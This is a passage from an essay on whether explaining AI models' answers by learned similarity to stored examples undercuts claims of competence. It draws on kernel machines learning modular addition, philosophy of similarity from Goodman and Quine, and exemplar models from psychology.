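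For multiplication, the learned blocks look irregular at first, and the stripes appear only after sorting the numbers by their discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to get them. With modulus 5 and base 2, the logarithm of 3 is 3, because 2³ = 8, which is 3 modulo 5, and the logarithm of 4 is 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding the logarithms, and 2⁵ = 32, which is 2 modulo 5, the right answer. So the machine had a regular measure of similarity, but it looked random to anyone who didn't know about this link between multiplication and logarithms. The researchers expect that the structure of learned features in other areas may be hard to recognise for the same reason.

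They found the same kind of pattern in neural networks with one hidden layer trained on half of the pairs. These networks also fitted their training data long before they succeeded on new pairs. Transforming their inputs with a random circulant pattern made learning much faster. When trained on only 17.5% of the pairs, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with ordinary inputs had not done so after 3,000.

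### Does the machine add?

There is a known method for modular addition that works with angles, the Fourier Multiplication Algorithm. It turns each number into several angles, one for each "frequency". At frequency 1, the number a becomes a fifths of a turn (for modulus 5), at frequency 2 it becomes 2a fifths, and so on, always dropping full turns. The algorithm then adds the angles of the two numbers at each frequency, by multiplying the complex numbers that represent them. Finally, it compares the resulting angles with those of every possible answer. For the query (2, 4), the angles in fifths of a turn are:

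| Frequency | Number 2 | Number 4 | Their sum | Answer 1 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An answer's score is the average cosine of the gaps between its angles and those in the "sum" column. For answer 1, all the gaps are zero, so the score is 1. For answer 3 and the other wrong answers, the gaps are spread evenly around the circle, so the cosines cancel and the score is 0.

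Earlier work had argued that neural networks, including a small transformer, solve modular addition by converting numbers into angles. Mallinar and colleagues think their kernel machine does too. Multiplying by a circulant table is equivalent to converting a number into its angles, rescaling each frequency and converting back. A similarity measure with circulant blocks therefore compares numbers by their angles without being programmed to.

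They also prove that a kernel machine can carry out the algorithm exactly. The theorem covers subtraction, with a similar argument for addition, and assumes a quadratic kernel and a training set that contains every possible pair. A machine that has seen every pair would get them all right anyway, so the theorem matters because it shows that the machine's outputs match the algorithm's for any list of numbers, including lists that don't represent a pair.

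The theorem does not cover the machine from the experiments. It uses a separate M for each possible answer, which the researchers wrote by hand, whereas the real machine learns a single M for all answers and is trained on only some of the pairs. The researchers only conjecture that the real machine works in the same way. Truong and colleagues overstate the result by calling it a proof that the Recursive Feature Machine learns such features and uses them to implement the algorithm. Together, the real machine's perfect accuracy, the pattern in its M and the success of random circulant patterns make the conjecture plausible.

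### How the measure and the regression divide the work

In the circle example, the feature map computed the sum. The Recursive Feature Machine cannot work like that, because M only transforms the one-hot code linearly. A linear map sends (a, b) to u(a) + v(b), the sum of a list that depends on a and a list that depends on b. Suppose it sent all pairs with the same sum to the same point. Raising a by one would then move the point by a fixed amount, whatever the current sum. Five such steps on the five-number clock lead back to the original pair, so five times that amount must be zero. The amount must therefore be zero, and the map would send every pair to the same point.

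The kernel therefore also needs its nonlinear part, which in the quadratic kernel is the squaring. M ensures that pairs with the same sum tend to use matching stripes, and squaring turns the match into greater similarity. The regression that sets the coefficients then combines many such similarities to link each sum to its answer. M contains no answers, so it would work equally well if someone renamed them "red", "blue" and so on. The regression would learn the new names.

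None of these parts can do modular addition on its own. However, the squaring and the regression were there from the first round, when the machine got almost no new pairs right. It learned the measure in the later rounds. If we should credit the finished machine with an ability to add, that ability depends on all the parts, but learning the measure produced it.

Mallinar and colleagues also construct a solution by hand that needs only four coordinates. It places each of the two numbers on its own circle and multiplies the two points, which adds their angles. The kernel machines and neural networks learned different solutions that use many more dimensions, so a method's success doesn't tell us which of several possible measures it has learned.

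### A machine that learned only half the lesson

In a follow-up paper, *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) found training sets from which the same machine learns much less. They again used modulus 61 and trained the machine on all pairs except the 61 "doubles", such as (3, 3). It got every double wrong. When they removed one random pair from the training set, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from 0% to 98% with the Gaussian kernel. With the quadratic kernel they had to remove more pairs, and accuracy reached 62% after 100 and 91% after 200.

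M shows why less data helps. Without the doubles, whenever the training set contains (a, b), it also contains (b, a). The machine then learns just one strong stripe, for difference 0, in the blocks of M that compare first with second numbers. As a result, a pair is similar to its mirror image but to no other pair with the same sum.

We can check this with modulus 5 by setting c(0) to 1 and all other stripes to 0. For the query (2, 4), the stored pair (4, 2) has a similarity of (1 + 1)² = 4. Eight other pairs have a similarity of 1, two for each wrong answer. The right answer therefore gets a total weight of 4, and each wrong answer gets 2. But a double such as (3, 3) is its own mirror image, so no other pair adds weight to the right answer, and its total is 0.

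The machine has learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter and nothing else about addition. This is enough to relate every training pair to another one, so training never requires it to learn more. Removing a random pair breaks the symmetry by leaving its mirror image without a partner. When Tomàs and colleagues removed pairs together with their mirror images, which keeps the symmetry, accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near zero however many they removed.

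There are other symmetries of the same kind, and every pair is the exception to one of them. When trained on all pairs but one, the machine got the remaining pair wrong, as the fixed kernel did in the modulus 5 example.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting the machine with the single-stripe pattern, using modulus 29 and training on a random half of the pairs. If M contains only the mirror symmetry, the machine should get a new pair right exactly when that pair's mirror image is in the training set. This prediction was correct for every new pair. Knowing the learned measure let them predict which new pairs the machine would solve, and raw distance would not have helped.

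Symmetrical data do not always lead to failure. When Tomàs and colleagues left out the doubles but started the machine with the stripe for a different symmetry, it got all the doubles right. They also point out that modular addition is unusual because its symmetries determine the task completely. Most data have nothing comparable, and it is unclear whether handwritten digits have any meaningful group of symmetries.

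### Other ways to learn a measure

The Recursive Feature Machine uses the average gradient outer product on the educated guess that the weights of a trained neural network layer emphasise the same directions as this average. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) derived a rival rule for which directions a layer emphasises. They started from the fact that, once training has settled, the pull of the training examples on each weight must exactly balance weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking the weights. They also constructed special cases in which their rule holds and the older one is provably wrong.

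With the new rule, the Recursive Feature Machine also learned addition modulo 61 from half of the pairs, again with a late jump to 100% accuracy. Its M also had circulant blocks, but they differed from those the older rule produced on the same training pairs. This fits the finding that almost any circulant pattern works. Researchers still dispute how networks learn their features, but the explanation of how this task becomes solvable does not depend on the answer.

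Both rules also work on a form of parity. Each input had 50 coordinates, but the answer depended on the product of only two, three or four of them. With up to 50,000 examples, both versions of the machine learned which coordinates mattered. When four matter, a measure that ignores the other 46 leaves only 16 different inputs, and lookup works because there are plenty of stored examples of each. In modular addition both numbers always matter, so the measure has to relate them to each other.

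The benefit is much smaller on ordinary data. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared the methods on 120 tabular datasets. A fixed kernel classified 83.7% of the test cases correctly on average, and the learned kernels about 85%. Distance in the original columns is apparently a reasonable measure of similarity for most of these tasks, so learning a different measure adds little.

### From arithmetic to language

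Modular addition is a small algebraic task, very different from modeling language. With modulus 61, one can list every possible input, state the rule in a line and check every answer. The task's symmetries explain the pattern in M. We can't list every possible text in the same way, and nobody knows of a rule or set of symmetries from which we could work out what a good similarity measure for language should look like.

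The machines also differ, since the Recursive Feature Machine learns one linear transformation of its inputs, while a transformer computes its features through many nonlinear layers. M also stays the same for every query after training, so it is a frozen measure. It can serve more than one task if the input indicates which one to do. Mallinar and colleagues trained a machine on both x + y and x² + y², with an extra digit to mark the task, and it learned the two at different times. But the machine cannot build a new measure from examples in a prompt, as a language model might.

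The arithmetic results therefore can't show whether a language model's answers depend on a similarity measure that captures all of a task's structure or only part of it, like the mirror symmetry. A machine can fit its training data perfectly with either kind of measure, and with the same kernel and fitting procedure, a single training pair can determine which one it learns.

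## If any similarity may be learned, does the explanation still say anything?

The Recursive Feature Machine got new sums right once it had learned a suitable measure of similarity. But we can find a suitable measure for any success or failure, so an explanation by learned similarity may be compatible with anything a program could do.

### Every classifier is a nearest-neighbour lookup

A classifier is a function f that assigns every input to one of a limited number of classes. Nearest-neighbour lookup can reproduce any classifier if we are free to choose the feature space:

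1. Let the feature map be f itself. Every class gets its own point, and φ(x) is the point of the class that f assigns to x.
2. Store one example of each class, together with the name of that class.
3. Take any query x. The stored example of the class f(x) lies at the same point as x, so its distance is zero. All other stored examples lie at other points.
4. The lookup returns the answer of the nearest example, which is f(x).

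Suppose f sorts whole numbers into primes and non-primes, and the store contains 89 (prime) and 100 (not prime). If the query is 91, the nearest stored number is 89, so lookup by ordinary distance returns "prime", which is wrong because 91 is 7 × 13. In the feature space, 91 lies at the same point as 100, so lookup correctly returns "not prime". Lookup in the feature space is also correct for every other whole number, with only these two stored examples.

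The same trick works for functions that return numbers. If K(x, x′) is defined as f(x)·f(x′), a kernel machine that stores one example x₁ for which f is not zero, with coefficient 1/f(x₁), returns f(x) for every x. The machine that computed 13 × 12 from the stored example 2 × 3 = 6 did this with multiplication as f. A language model that always picks the most probable next token is a classifier with one class per token, so the proof also covers it.

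If any similarity may be learned, then a pocket calculator and a table of memorised answers both work by similarity to stored examples in some feature space. No result could count against such a description, so it is not evidence that a program has or lacks competence.

The learned-similarity claim is slightly narrower, because it requires a feature space that training produced. This hardly helps, because training also produced the network's final output, and using that output as the feature map gives us f again. Real networks can come close to this. The tangent kernel that Guo and colleagues measured after training separated pictures by class, so most of the classification was already contained in the similarity measure.

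The proof depends on the word "some", though. A critic who names a particular layer, a distance and a store of examples makes a claim that can be false. On the supermarket question from Geng and colleagues, for example, the model alone answered correctly even though a stored neighbour pointed to the wrong chain, so it was not doing nearest-neighbour lookup in that store by plain distance.

### Alike in what respect?

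The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He points out that we don't group written letters just by how they look, since "a" looks more like "d" than like "A", and "m" looks more like "w" than like "M". If someone replies that all a's are alike in a certain respect, they have to say which one. Goodman rejects the suggestion that a's share a basic shape that survives stretching and bending. He fears that the best available answer is that all a's are alike in being a's, which only means that all a's are a's. The feature map in the proof likewise makes 91 and 100 alike in that f labels both "not prime".

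Counting shared properties gives a useful measure of similarity only if some properties count more than others. Suppose the world contains three things, a, b and c, and belonging to any group of them counts as a property. Then a and b share two properties, belonging to {a, b} and belonging to {a, b, c}. Every other pair also shares exactly two. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so if all properties count equally, everything is equally similar to everything else.

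Which similarities should count more depends on the purpose. Goodman imagines three glasses, two with a colourless liquid and one with a red liquid. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a vegetable dye. A thirsty person should group the two glasses of water together.

Biologists met the problem in practice in the 1960s and 1970s, when a school called numerical taxonomy hoped to classify organisms without relying on any theory, by computing their overall similarity from many measured traits. Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010) recounts that the groups changed when the researchers changed how they condensed the traits. The researchers also had to decide how similar two organisms must be to belong in the same group. Bacteriologists tended to choose 70%, while other biologists chose anything from 90%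 to 99%.

Goodman applies the point to prediction as well. He is certain that the future will resemble the past, but since it will do so whatever happens, knowing this doesn't help anyone predict it. If we plot some measurements on a graph, we can draw a curve through all of them and through any next point we like. Similarly, "The model will treat a new input like the similar inputs it was trained on" becomes a prediction only when we know which inputs the model treats as similar.

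He compares similarity with motion. "It is moving" is incomplete until we name a frame of reference, and "they are similar" is incomplete until we name a respect in which they are similar. Naming the frame completes the first statement, but naming the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Two reviews that are similar in being unfavourable are two unfavourable reviews. So if a critic explains that a model puts "I would rather have watched paint dry" near "the movie was bad" because both are unfavourable, the explanation depends on the model's ability to detect that a review is unfavourable, and calling this similarity adds nothing to it.

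### Standards that come before learning and standards that come from it

Willard Van Orman Quine, in the essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), was more interested in where standards of similarity come from, and thought that one of them must be innate. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he says that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. He argues that without some such spacing of qualities before any learning, we could never acquire a habit, because all stimuli would be equally alike.

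This standard then changes. In another passage, reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine writes that natural selection presumably gave us a sense of similarity that fits the regularities of nature well enough for simple predictions. As we grow up, this sense develops and we acquire several standards instead of one. Eventually we gain standards from science that depend on its theories. The course handout *Natural kinds* (2016) gives the example of whales, which look like fish but are classed with the mammals once we look a bit deeper.

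An explanation by similarity is informative when the standard of similarity is innate. The spacing of colours and shapes was there before the reward, so it predicts the response to the pink ellipse. The explanation is much less informative for a zoologist who groups whales with cows. The zoologist judges them similar only because of what zoology has found out about them, so the similarity cannot explain that knowledge. The kernel of an untrained network is comparable to Quine's innate spacing, since it comes before the data. The kernel of a trained network is more like the zoologist's standard. It may be very good, but its quality is part of what we wanted to explain.

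### Can the act of comparing fix the respects?

Goodman's objection threatened much of psychology, where theories of memory, learning and categorisation all appeal to similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agree with him that similarity is flexible, "even disturbingly flexible", and that an explanation has to specify the respects in which things are similar. But they argue that these respects do not vary arbitrarily, because the process of comparison helps to select them.

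They illustrate this with an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, published in 1977, when Poland and Hungary had communist governments. Participants had to choose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three:

| Countries on the list | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Poland, Hungary | 49% | 36% |
| Sweden, Norway, Hungary | 14% | 60% |

Replacing Poland with Norway reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary, although nothing about either country had changed. When Poland is on the list, the countries divide naturally by political system, and Austria goes with Sweden. When Norway is on it, they divide more naturally by geography, and Austria goes with Hungary.

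One could invent such an explanation for any result. Tversky had better evidence, because different people had sorted the same sets of countries into groups, and their groupings predicted the change in the similarity judgements. He found the relevant respect without looking at the judgements he wanted to explain. We can't find the feature map in the proof this way, because we can only write it down if we already have all the answers.

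Medin and colleagues also think that Goodman oversimplifies by treating similarity as the sharing of one property. Protagoras makes a similar complaint in Plato's dialogue, where he grants that white resembles black in some way but thinks it unfair to call things alike because of one small point. Most judgements of similarity combine many properties, and how people combine them is a separate question. Research on categorisation suggests that people multiply rather than add. If each mismatch halves the similarity, for instance, the first lowers it by a half and the third by only an eighth. If people added instead, each mismatch would lower it by the same amount. A theory of similarity therefore contains more than a list of respects, because it can list them all and still be wrong about how people combine them.

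To compare two things, we also have to decide which of their parts correspond. If one person wears a black and white striped shirt with red and green checked trousers, and another wears a black and white checked shirt with red and green striped trousers, the shirts match in colour but not in pattern, while the striped garments match in pattern but not in colour. Medin and colleagues suggest that people look for one consistent set of correspondences, as they do when they understand an analogy. When we compare an atom with the solar system, the electrons correspond to the planets because both revolve around something, and it doesn't matter that the sun is yellow. On this view, similarity can include matching structure, which Chollet assigns to a different kind of abstraction.

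These replies give Goodman what he asked for by naming the respects in which things are similar, or at least a process that selects those respects. The account of that process makes the explanation informative. A critic who only asserts that a model "goes by similarity" gives no such account, so the assertion lacks that information. Robert Goldstone's *The role of similarity in categorization* (1994) grants that the objections have merit, but concludes that similarity can be constrained and sophisticated enough to give at least a partial account of many categories.

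### A learned measure with very little freedom

Psychologists already had a learned measure of similarity in the 1980s. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky published an exemplar model of the kind described earlier, with adjustable attention weights. In a simple version of it, the similarity between a new item x and a remembered example xᵢ is

s(x, xᵢ) = exp(−c·[w₁d₁ + … + w_m·d_m])

where d₁ to d_m are the differences between the two on each dimension, such as size or colour. The attention weights w₁ to w_m are shares that add up to 1, and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The probability that a person puts x in category A is then

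P(A) = (total similarity of x to the stored members of A) / (total similarity of x to all stored examples)

This is a kernel smoother that gives members of A the answer 1 and everything else the answer 0.

The measure can change only by shifting weight between dimensions, which rules out a lot. Suppose someone has learned that a small black figure belongs to A, while a small white one and a large black one belong to B, and must now classify a large white figure. The new figure differs from the member of A in both size and colour, so its distance from that example is 1 whatever the weights are. It differs from each member of B in only one way, so its distance from them is never more than 1. The member of A can therefore never be the most similar of the three, and P(A) cannot exceed one third. With c = 2, P(A) is 0.16 if size and colour count equally and 0.11 if only size counts.

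Now suppose people regularly put the large white figure in A, perhaps because they think members of B have exactly one of the two properties "large" and "white". No choice of attention weights could explain this, so we would have to reject this version of the model. With a free feature map, we could explain it by letting the map record only whether a figure has exactly one of the two properties, so that the large white figure coincides with the small black one.

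The experiments relied on this constraint. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky first had people identify 16 items individually. He used their mistakes to build a map in which items that people often confused lie close together. He then used the same map to predict how people would sort the items in four categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate, but only when he assumed that attention changes the similarities from task to task.

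If a researcher may choose the weights that best fit people's answers, some of the model's accuracy comes from the fitting. Nosofsky's model reduces this freedom further with the hypothesis that people distribute their attention so as to categorise as well as possible. We can then calculate the weights from the task before seeing anyone's answers. His 1986 experiments gave this hypothesis some support, but also some evidence that people store examples they had only inferred. This gives theorists back some freedom, because a theorist who may invent stored examples can explain nearly as much as one who may invent the similarity measure.

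The model was also tested mostly on simple tasks. Medin (2010), looking back on this research, notes that most of the items were visual figures with little meaning for the participants, and that the tasks usually took less than an hour and involved two categories. Researchers assumed that people's representation of the items was fixed except for the attention weights, which he calls a convenient assumption. The dimensions are fairly clear when figures vary in size and colour. Nobody has a comparable list of dimensions for sentences, and a language model has to learn its dimensions as well as their weights.

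### Examples, abstractions and rules

Even a successful exemplar model does not settle whether people store examples. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a memory for examples from a memory for abstractions. A model consists of stored information and a process that uses that information, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

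The regression line from the discussion of attention, fitted to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), shows how. One program keeps only the line's slope, 2, while another keeps both observations and computes a weighted sum of their outcomes for every query. Both return 20 for x = 10 and agree on every other input, so we couldn't tell from their answers which program has the abstraction.

We can tell the two programs apart by changing what they store. If we change the second outcome from 4 to 6, the program that stores the observations returns 2·2 + 4·6 = 28, while the program that stores the slope still returns 20. We can often do this with a computer program, though it is hardly possible with people.

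Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater (1998) asked the related question of how following a rule differs from using similarity. On their account, both match a new item with something in memory. A rule has a condition more general than the item, which the item either satisfies or doesn't. In a similarity comparison, the stored example is about as specific as the new item, and the match can be partial. They regard these as two regions in a wider range of possible methods, some of which are neither. They also doubt that one can test rules against similarity in general, rather than one specific model against another.

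By this standard, the lookup that sorts primes from non-primes uses a rule, because it compares 91 with 100 only by whether each is prime, and the match is all or nothing. It does not compare by similarity in Hahn and Chater's sense, even though we can describe it as a search for the nearest example. Their distinction also suggests asking how much detail about particular examples remains in a network's features and whether partial matches affect its answer.

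### Restrictions that make the claim informative

To get an informative claim, we have to restrict the feature map, the use of the stored examples, or both. There are several ways to do this, and we can test each one on the lookup for primes. If the lookup satisfies a restriction, that restriction is too weak.

The explanation still rules something out if the feature map must be simple or fixed beforehand. If we must choose the map before seeing any answers, we can't use f. The fixed-kernel claim includes this restriction. A weaker version allows learning but limits the choice of maps, as Nosofsky's attention weights do. Suppose the inputs have ten yes-or-no properties, so that there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. If training can only select which of the ten properties count, there are 1,024 possible maps. With a given store and a fixed rule for ties,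 lookup can then produce at most 1,024 of those classifiers, and the claim excludes the rest. If any map is allowed and the store contains both classes, lookup can produce every classifier that agrees with the stored answers.

A critic who asks for a simple map has to name the family of maps allowed, for example those that only stretch or drop coordinates. "Simple" alone is too vague, because a test for primes takes only a few lines of code, and so does the map that solves modular addition.

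We could require that removing particular stored examples changes the answer. This would exclude the prime lookup. If its store contains two primes, 89 and 97, we can delete either without changing any answer, because the examples only name the classes and the map sorts numbers into them. The requirement would also exclude any other program that has replaced its examples with an abstraction. The nearest-neighbour language model of Khandelwal and colleagues meets it in at least some cases, such as the rugby example, where the probability it assigned to the right word came almost entirely from one stored passage.

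The feature map has to stay the same during this test. The Recursive Feature Machine's answers clearly depended on the single pair that Tomàs and colleagues left out of its training set, but only because the machine learned a different similarity measure without it. An ordinary network has no separate store of examples, so retraining it without one example can change both its measure and the answers based on that measure. A change in the answers is then weak evidence of lookup.

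**Requiring answers to vary smoothly with distance** excludes sharp boundaries. If people may vote from the age of 18, a program that applies the rule switches from "no" to "yes" on the 18th birthday, but a program whose answers vary smoothly with age must give nearly the same answer that day as the day before. The requirement also excludes parity if distance is the number of bits that differ.

However, requiring smoothness in a learned space rules out very little. The lookup for primes is perfectly smooth in its own feature space, where numbers at distance zero always get the same answer. A network can also stretch the space around a boundary, as happened in the network that Guo and colleagues trained on a square wave. The requirement is useful only if the distances come from something other than the answers. Nosofsky, for example, took his distances from people's mistakes in a different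 task.

**One map for many tasks.** The map for primes can't be used to decide whether a number is even, because it sends 2 and 3 to the same point and any lookup in that space gives them the same answer. Requiring one map to serve several tasks therefore excludes maps that contain the answers to only one. This requirement is still too weak if we know all the tasks in advance, because the map could list the answers to each. Some of the tasks must therefore have played no part in the choice of the map.

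A language model that recomputes its similarity measure for each prompt uses many maps, even though its weights stay the same, so this restriction has to apply to the procedure that produces the maps. If critics may pick a new map for every prompt after seeing the answers, they can use the trick from the proof each time.

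## If the description is true, does it take anything away from the competence?

Suppose a critic has named a feature map and a store of examples, and has shown that a model's answers come from comparing its input with those examples. The description is then informative and true. The critic still needs a further argument to show that the model's ability is worth less than it seemed, though critics tend to assume this.

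The Recursive Feature Machine fits the description exactly and still got every new sum modulo 61 right, so it is competent at modular addition. Any argument from similarity to a lack of competence therefore fails, at least for this machine.

### The argument in steps

The critic's argument could run as follows:

1. The model answers by comparing its input with stored examples in a learned feature space.
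2. This comparison explains why its answers are right.
3. Anyone who accepts this explanation has to reject the explanation that the model is competent.
4. The explanation by similarity is the better of the two.
5. So we have no reason to think that the model is competent.

Even if the model compares inputs with examples, the comparison only partly explains why its answers are right. On the five-number clock, (2, 4) and (3, 3) count as similar only if training has produced a similarity measure that depends on the sum. Without that measure, the comparison gives a wrong answer.

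### Do the two explanations compete?

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner call one way of getting from step 2 to step 3 the Redescription Fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't have some capacity simply because we can describe its workings in less abstract terms, such as statistical calculations or next-token predictions. One could argue in the same way that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner add that such an argument becomes valid if it comes with evidence that a system of that description is inherently incapable of having the capacity.

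Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar result by requiring that a debunking explanation compete with the one it would replace. Most people accept that we can explain a human action both psychologically and in terms of nerve cells, and it isn't obvious that either rules out the other. The same holds for explanations that refer to training. Predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so saying that a model was trained to predict the next token leaves open whether it learned arithmetic.

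Both papers mainly discuss descriptions such as "it only multiplies matrices" and mention similarity only in passing, so applying their arguments to similarity goes beyond what they cover. The result depends on which claim the critic makes. Matrix multiplication is compatible with every possible pattern of success and failure, and so is similarity by some unspecified learned measure, as the lookup for primes showed, so neither description counts against competence. But Grzankowski and colleagues grant that "superficial pattern matching" does make predictions, for instance that a model will fail when someone changes a task slightly. The fixed-kernel claim also makes predictions of this kind.

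When a critic has named the learned measure of similarity, whether the explanation takes anything away from the competence depends on the measure. It takes nothing away in the case of the machine that learned modular addition, because that machine adds by comparing pairs with the measure and combining the results.

### Is the explanation by similarity simpler?

Even where the two explanations compete, the critic has to show that similarity is the better one. The usual argument is that it is more parsimonious, because it seems to need only examples and a comparison, while the rival adds an ability. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony decides between explanations only if all else is equal, and it often isn't. An explanation that fits any output a model might produce is simple, but we can't use it to predict what the model will do next.

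With a learned measure, similarity may not even be simpler. "It adds modulo 61" fits in one line and predicts the machine's answers to all 3,721 pairs. To predict the same answers from similarity, we need the kernel, the training pairs, their coefficients and the table M, which has 14,884 entries. Nor does the one-line explanation add a hidden part to the machine. Calling the machine competent is a claim about what its parts reliably do together. (Parsimony has more force against consciousness, which would be something additional.)

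The comparison has a different result for the machine that Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin trained without the doubles. Saying that this machine adds modulo 61 wrongly predicts that it can add (3, 3), while saying that it has only learned to match mirror images correctly predicts that it can't. Learned similarity explains this machine's behavior better than competence does, so an explanation by learned similarity can be deflationary, depending on the particular measure the machine learned.

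### Descriptions that entail limits

The deflationist's best defence is that some descriptions show a system to be incapable of something, and the Redescription Fallacy has an exception for these. For example, describing a program as a lookup in the multiplication table implies that it can't answer 13 × 12.

Training can also produce a measure with such limits, so a learned measure need not be abstract. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman discusses BERT, an earlier language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that it relied partly on word overlap, treating a sentence as a consequence whenever all its words occurred in the other one. This rule wrongly implies that "the editor thanked the author" follows from "the editor was thanked by the author". BERT had learned the rule from data, and on common test sets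 it usually gives the right answer.

Some limits follow from the way a program combines its examples, whatever measure of similarity it uses. A kernel smoother that returns numbers can't get 13 × 12 from the table either, because its output never exceeds the largest stored answer. This is the kind of proof of incapacity that Millière and Buckner ask for. But it doesn't apply to a program that writes its answer digit by digit, as many language models do. The digits 1, 5 and 6 all occur in the table's answers, so a smoother that chooses one digit at a time can write the right answer, 156, if its measure of similarity leads it to the right digits.

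### Lookup or representation?

A deflationist can also object that calling the descriptions compatible avoids a factual question that Yetman insists on, which is whether a model retrieves memorised answers or works with representations. By a representation he means, roughly, an internal state that carries information about some feature and helps cause behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change a little. A language model that only retrieved memorised answers would be a poor candidate for reasoning, however we described it.

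Yetman argues that language models do not always work by retrieval. One of his cases is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on move sequences from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. In one version of the experiment, they left a quarter of the tree of possible games out of the training data. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games from the whole tree, which a table of memorised sequences could not have done.

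In another study, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers in 34% of cases. To rule out memorised pairs, they reassigned the codes in a way that kept the relations between the colours, and the figure was 36%. When they reassigned the codes randomly, it was 13%. The model used the structure of the colour space, but its ability to name colours was modest, since it missed almost two thirds of them even with three guesses.

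These results count against memorised lookup but not against learned similarity, because Othello-GPT might compare positions by features that record which squares are occupied and by whom. Yetman makes a related point about approximate retrieval, using an imagined translation program that stores French words under the letter pairs of English ones. Given the unfamiliar word "kitty", the program finds that "ki", "it" and "tt" also occur in "kitten" and returns "chaton". Yetman counts the stored sets of letter pairs as representations, so he regards approximate retrieval as one way of using representations rather than an alternative to using them.

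That seems right, but showing that a model uses representations refutes the charge of memorised lookup without establishing competence, which depends on what the model represents. The same program has representations and is hopeless at translating. If its only entries were "kitten" and "cat", it would translate "city" as "chaton", because "city" shares the letter pair "it" with "kitten" and no letter pair with "cat".

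### Was similarity ever a lowly process?

The deflationary argument relies partly on ranking similarity as a primitive process and reasoning as an advanced one. Several philosophers and scientists reject this ranking.

Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, connects image-recognition networks with an old problem about abstract ideas. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this, since nobody can picture such a triangle. Buckner suggests reading Locke's idea as a region in a space of perceived similarity. Triangles of different shapes and sizes start out scattered among squares in this space. The mind, or a network, then transforms the space until the triangles lie closer to one another than to the squares. In the same way, a cat seen from the front may at first resemble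 a dog seen from the front more than a cat seen from behind, but after abstraction it lies closer to the other cat than to the dog.

Buckner traces the method to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1979, which alternated two kinds of unit. One kind detects a feature, such as a vertical edge, at a particular place. The other kind combines the outputs of neighbouring detectors, so that it responds wherever the edge appears among them. A small example shows what this does to similarity. Suppose four detectors look for an edge at four places, and a combining unit takes the largest of their outputs:

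| Picture | Detectors | Combining unit |
|---|---|---|
| Edge at the second place | 0100 | 1 |
| Edge at the third place | 0010 | 1 |
| No edge | 0000 | 0 |

The detectors' outputs for the first picture differ in one position from those for the picture without an edge, and in two positions from those for the other picture with an edge. The first picture is therefore closer to the one without an edge when compared by these outputs. But the combining unit gives the same output for both pictures with an edge. Deep networks repeat such steps many times, using detectors learned in training.

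On this account, changing what counts as similar is a large part of what philosophers called abstraction. Buckner's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations. With the search switched off, the networks still won 85% of their games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games for every move. Buckner says that he has described one important component of intelligence and that others may be necessary. He is also writing about networks for images and board positions, so extending his account to language requires separate evidence.

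Things can be similar without sharing features. The networks in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) handled test data that shared no features with their training data. The paper compares this to analogy, which also relates things by their structure.

Douglas Hofstadter has argued for decades that analogy is the core of thinking. Much of his work used puzzles with strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to? Replacing the last letter with its successor fails because z has none. One can answer wyz by treating xyz as the mirror image of abc at the other end of the alphabet, so that the first letter changes to the one before it. No measure of similarity fixed in advance would reveal this match, and the hard part of the puzzle is finding the right way to compare the strings.

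Hofstadter, then, would find "it only finds similarities" an odd complaint about a mind. He still criticized language models, but his judgment depended on what they could do. In a 2022 essay for The Economist, he reported that GPT-3 gave a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and he called the model clueless because of answers like this one. By 2023, newer models had made him much less sure.

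Buckner goes further in *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds*, arguing that similarity-based judgement can be rational. On his view, a practical inference is basically an act of categorising a situation. It can be rational without language if the comparison responds to the animal's reasons for acting and relies on features that matter in its environment. Kever (2017), in *Do animals think rationally?*, reports one of his examples. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, whose kicks can crush a skull, but lions in one Tanzanian reserve have reportedly learned that giraffes get stuck and trip in a sandy river bed. A lion that sorted animals by appearance alone would treat every giraffe the same. This is a field observation, though, and a simple learned association between sand and easy prey might also explain it.

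### If brains interpolate too

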